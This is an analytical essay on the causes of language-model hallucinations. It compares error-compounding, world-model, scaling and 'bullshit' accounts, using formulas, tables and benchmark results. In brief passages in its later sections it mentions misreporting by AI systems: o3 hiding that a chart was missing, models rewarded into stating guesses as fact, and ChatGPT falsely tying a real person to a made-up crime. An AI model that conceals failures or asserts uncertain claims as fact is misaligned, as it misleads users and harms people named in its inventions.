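Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, blames the habit of writing one token at a time. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records his explanation of "hallucinations". Each new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is e and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

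P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of error per token | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 500 tokens | Length at which half are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.7% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% | 693 tokens |

The same formula can support a more hopeful conclusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small improvement in the accuracy of each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. In the table, raising that accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets the model finish a task ten times as long.

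LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists it as one of three assumptions. The other two are that the chance of error is constant and that the model can never recover from an error.

The chance of error varies from token to token. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city of five million people", the risk is large at "Sydney" and almost zero at "of". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, suggest using separate error rates for the few tokens that matter and for all the rest, though they took no measurements of their own. A 1,000-token answer is entirely correct 82 per cent of the time if 20 tokens each carry a 1 per cent risk of error and the others carry none, but only 0.004 per cent of the time if every token carries that risk.

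The errors aren't independent either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. LeCun's formula fitted the results badly. They proposed instead that small errors in attention build up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, with two directions in which the network can go wrong, accuracy on a task of length c is

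accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where r measures the noise in the network. With r set at 0.001, this gives a very different curve from compounding:

| Length of task | Threshold formula | Compounding, matched at length 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 82.6% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 68.2% |
| 40 | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 80 | 14.5% | 21.6% |

Accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly. GPT-3's accuracy on addition followed a broadly similar pattern as the numbers got longer. Qwen3-4B's carry errors also seem to arise when a small error pushes an estimate over a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their tasks well but failed completely on one, so it probably isn't a general law.

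The assumption that errors are permanent is the most clearly wrong. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a defence of it based on chess. According to this defence, a model that wrongly writes that White has captured the queen continues as if that were true and moves further from anything a chess writer would produce, and preventing this would take a collection of mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet. But in Tsui's experiment, a few thousand examples removed most of a small model's blind spot.

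Even a modest ability to recover from errors makes a large difference. Suppose a language model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, but a 10 per cent chance of getting back on track at each token after that. In the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 91 per cent, of the time, whereas without recovery it would almost never be. Miranda suggests testing whether this recovery model fits systems that use a proof checker, but gives no results yet. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that it does, because a system that tries again whenever Lean rejects a step can produce a correct proof far longer than 693 tokens.

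Compounding also can't explain errors at the start of an answer. GPT-2 gave "California" as the largest state, and GPT-4 began with "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime. The products GPT-4 always got wrong are only about four tokens long when written without commas. Compounding fits later errors better, such as when GPT-4 invented a factor to support its "No", or when ChatGPT added Mark Walters's name to an embezzlement it had already made up.

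LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. Brown University (2026) reported that he called them essentially a dead end in a talk there, and that his new company had raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn a model of the world instead.

### No model of the world

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a similar complaint. A few months before GPT-4 came out, he published seven predictions about it in Communications of the ACM's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He expected the new model to amaze people, but also to share the basic fault of GPT-3, "an inability to construct internal models of how the world works". Four of the predictions concern errors like the ones in question here:

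| Marcus's prediction | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| Foolish errors that are hard to foresee | Denied that 9677 is prime and made up a factor |
| Unreliable reasoning, despite solving many older test questions | Solved 95.5 per cent of a sample of school maths problems, but none of 25 long products |
| Common, fluent "hallucinations" | Invented 18 per cent of its references in literature reviews |
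| Output that other programs can't use reliably | Often had trouble using Wolfram Alpha |

Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would not be a general intelligence or solve the problem of aligning AI with human values, and he was right about both. Last, he predicted that trustworthy AI would eventually need more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning, and that historians in 2043 would see the early focus on language models as excessive. After the release, he wrote in a Communications of the ACM post that GPT-4 was amazing, but also a failure because it had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability.

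These were good predictions, but they don't show that he was right about the cause. Someone who thought GPT-4 only lacked a check would have made most of the same ones, and so would LeCun or McCoy.

Evidence from inside the networks suggests that his explanation is too sweeping. GPT-2 gathers facts about the Space Needle before it answers a question about its location, and some networks arrange the ten digits in a regular shape that helps them calculate. These are at least small pieces of an internal model. A missing world model fits GPT-2's contradictory stories best, and the program that Nye, Tessler and colleagues added to GPT-3 was in effect a tiny world model. But a general understanding of how the world works wouldn't include when Arve Hjalmar Holmen was born or what he has done, and at most would include the fact that a name isn't enough to answer from.

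### Whether larger models stop making silly mistakes

The blogger Scott Alexander took nearly the opposite view in *My Bet* (2022). He noticed that Marcus would repeatedly show a model failing at some easy task and argue that the task required real intelligence, and that the next model would then do it. Alexander expected this to continue, and bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes too.

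To support his case, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts that Marcus had used against older models. GPT-2 had added one trophy to two and got five, while the newer model got three. The newer model also no longer wrote that a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it. By Alexander's count, it succeeded on between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples.

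He also argued that some of the failures weren't really errors. GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which is sensible because a person from New Jersey who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the newer model gave English.

His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, however, because the newer GPT-3 probably differed from the original mainly in its post-training. Size clearly helped with short sums and well-known facts, but on TruthfulQA the largest GPT-3 repeated more misconceptions than the smallest. Alexander conceded that Marcus might still be right about some deeper limit, but denied that these examples revealed it.

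*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a test well suited to this disagreement. It has 544 questions that people can solve without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within each group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

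The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

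These results mostly support Alexander. The best models now make few silly mistakes, even on questions that Kelly and colleagues kept only because some earlier model had got them wrong. On the first question in each group, people working without a calculator averaged 90.8 per cent, so single mistakes don't distinguish the models from people. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether one person would get the same question right every time.

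But the remaining errors don't seem to have a single cause. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't make those because they read only text. In another 8 per cent, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for instance by giving the usual solution to a riddle after someone had changed the key detail. McCoy and colleagues' explanation fits those riddles well.

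The effect of extra reasoning also suggests several causes. When Kelly and colleagues cut the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual tasks. Time to calculate and review prevented many mistakes with symbols but hardly helped when the model had misread the picture.

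### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) offered a blunter explanation in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without caring whether they are true, unlike lies, which are meant to hide the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which is text produced without concern for truth but also without any intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. "Hard" bullshit includes that intention, so whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether a program can have intentions.

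"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) rejects both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because these words suggest that something unusual happens when the answer is false. The paper argues that the model produces text that looks as if a person wrote it, whether its answer is true or false.

The formula for next-token prediction has no term for truth, so it is fair to call the models indifferent to it. But this indifference applies equally to true and false answers, so it can't explain why a model gives one rather than the other. GPT-3 got two-digit sums right but often got five-digit sums wrong, though the formula was the same for both.

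The description also fits post-trained models less well, because developers reward them for correct answers and sometimes for admitting that they can't do a task. After such training, the GPT-5 reasoning model was far less likely than o3 to hide that a chart was missing. The truth affected what the model wrote, whether or not the model cares about anything.

The philosopher Sarah Fisher makes a related reply in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (2024). She agrees that a model can bullshit, which she defines as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that it need not do so if developers add suitable safeguards. This definition puts the charge of bullshitting very close to the missing-check account. It also makes the charge a claim about how a particular system works rather than about language models in general.

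### Causing an error and failing to catch it

GPT-3 presumably didn't check its two-digit additions any more than its five-digit ones. The lack of a check therefore can't be what made the longer sums go wrong. It can only explain why GPT-3 gave the wrong totals anyway. We can separate the two stages like this:

P(false answer) = P(wrong draft) × P(not caught | wrong draft)

A "draft" here is the answer the network would give without any check. Suppose a model drafts 40 wrong answers in 100 and a check stops 30 of them. Users see ten false answers, the same number they would see from a model that had no check but drafted only ten wrong answers. We therefore can't tell from the number of false answers whether drafting or checking has improved.

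The case for several causes is that wrong drafts arise in different ways, and that what helps with one often does little for another:

| Fault | Example | What would help | What a check from memory could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computation | GPT-4's long products | Written steps or a calculator | Flag the answer as doubtful |
| Missing knowledge | A birthday absent from the training text | A search engine | Show that the model is guessing |
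| False training text | Bad luck from a broken mirror | Training on better answers | Probably nothing, since the memory agrees with the answer |
| Reward for guessing | o4-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA | Scoring that penalises errors | Little, as long as guessing pays |

Unlike the other faults, the reward for guessing acts mainly at the second stage. It makes a model more likely to answer when the answer is uncertain, but it doesn't cause the gaps in what the model has learned.

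Defenders of a single cause can reasonably reply that nobody expects a model to know every birthday or multiply every pair of numbers. They want to explain why it states a wrong answer as fact when it could write "I don't know". A model that reliably recognised its doubtful answers and withheld them would rarely state a falsehood, whatever had gone wrong in the draft. In this sense, a missing check is behind most of the errors, including the false claim about Holmen, and it is the part that matters most to anyone harmed by a false claim.

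This reply works only if the network has a good enough signal, and for misconceptions it usually doesn't. The missing check may also be several faults, and repairing one wouldn't necessarily repair the others. In the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the check ran before the right total was available. Tsui's models could correct many planted errors, but their training included few examples of correction. The statistical theory of Kalai and colleagues points to scoring that gives no credit for expressing doubt.

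A model that abstains when uncertain also has to withhold some correct answers. The small models in Moon's study gave far fewer false answers once they abstained on most questions, but they hadn't become any better at detecting false answers.
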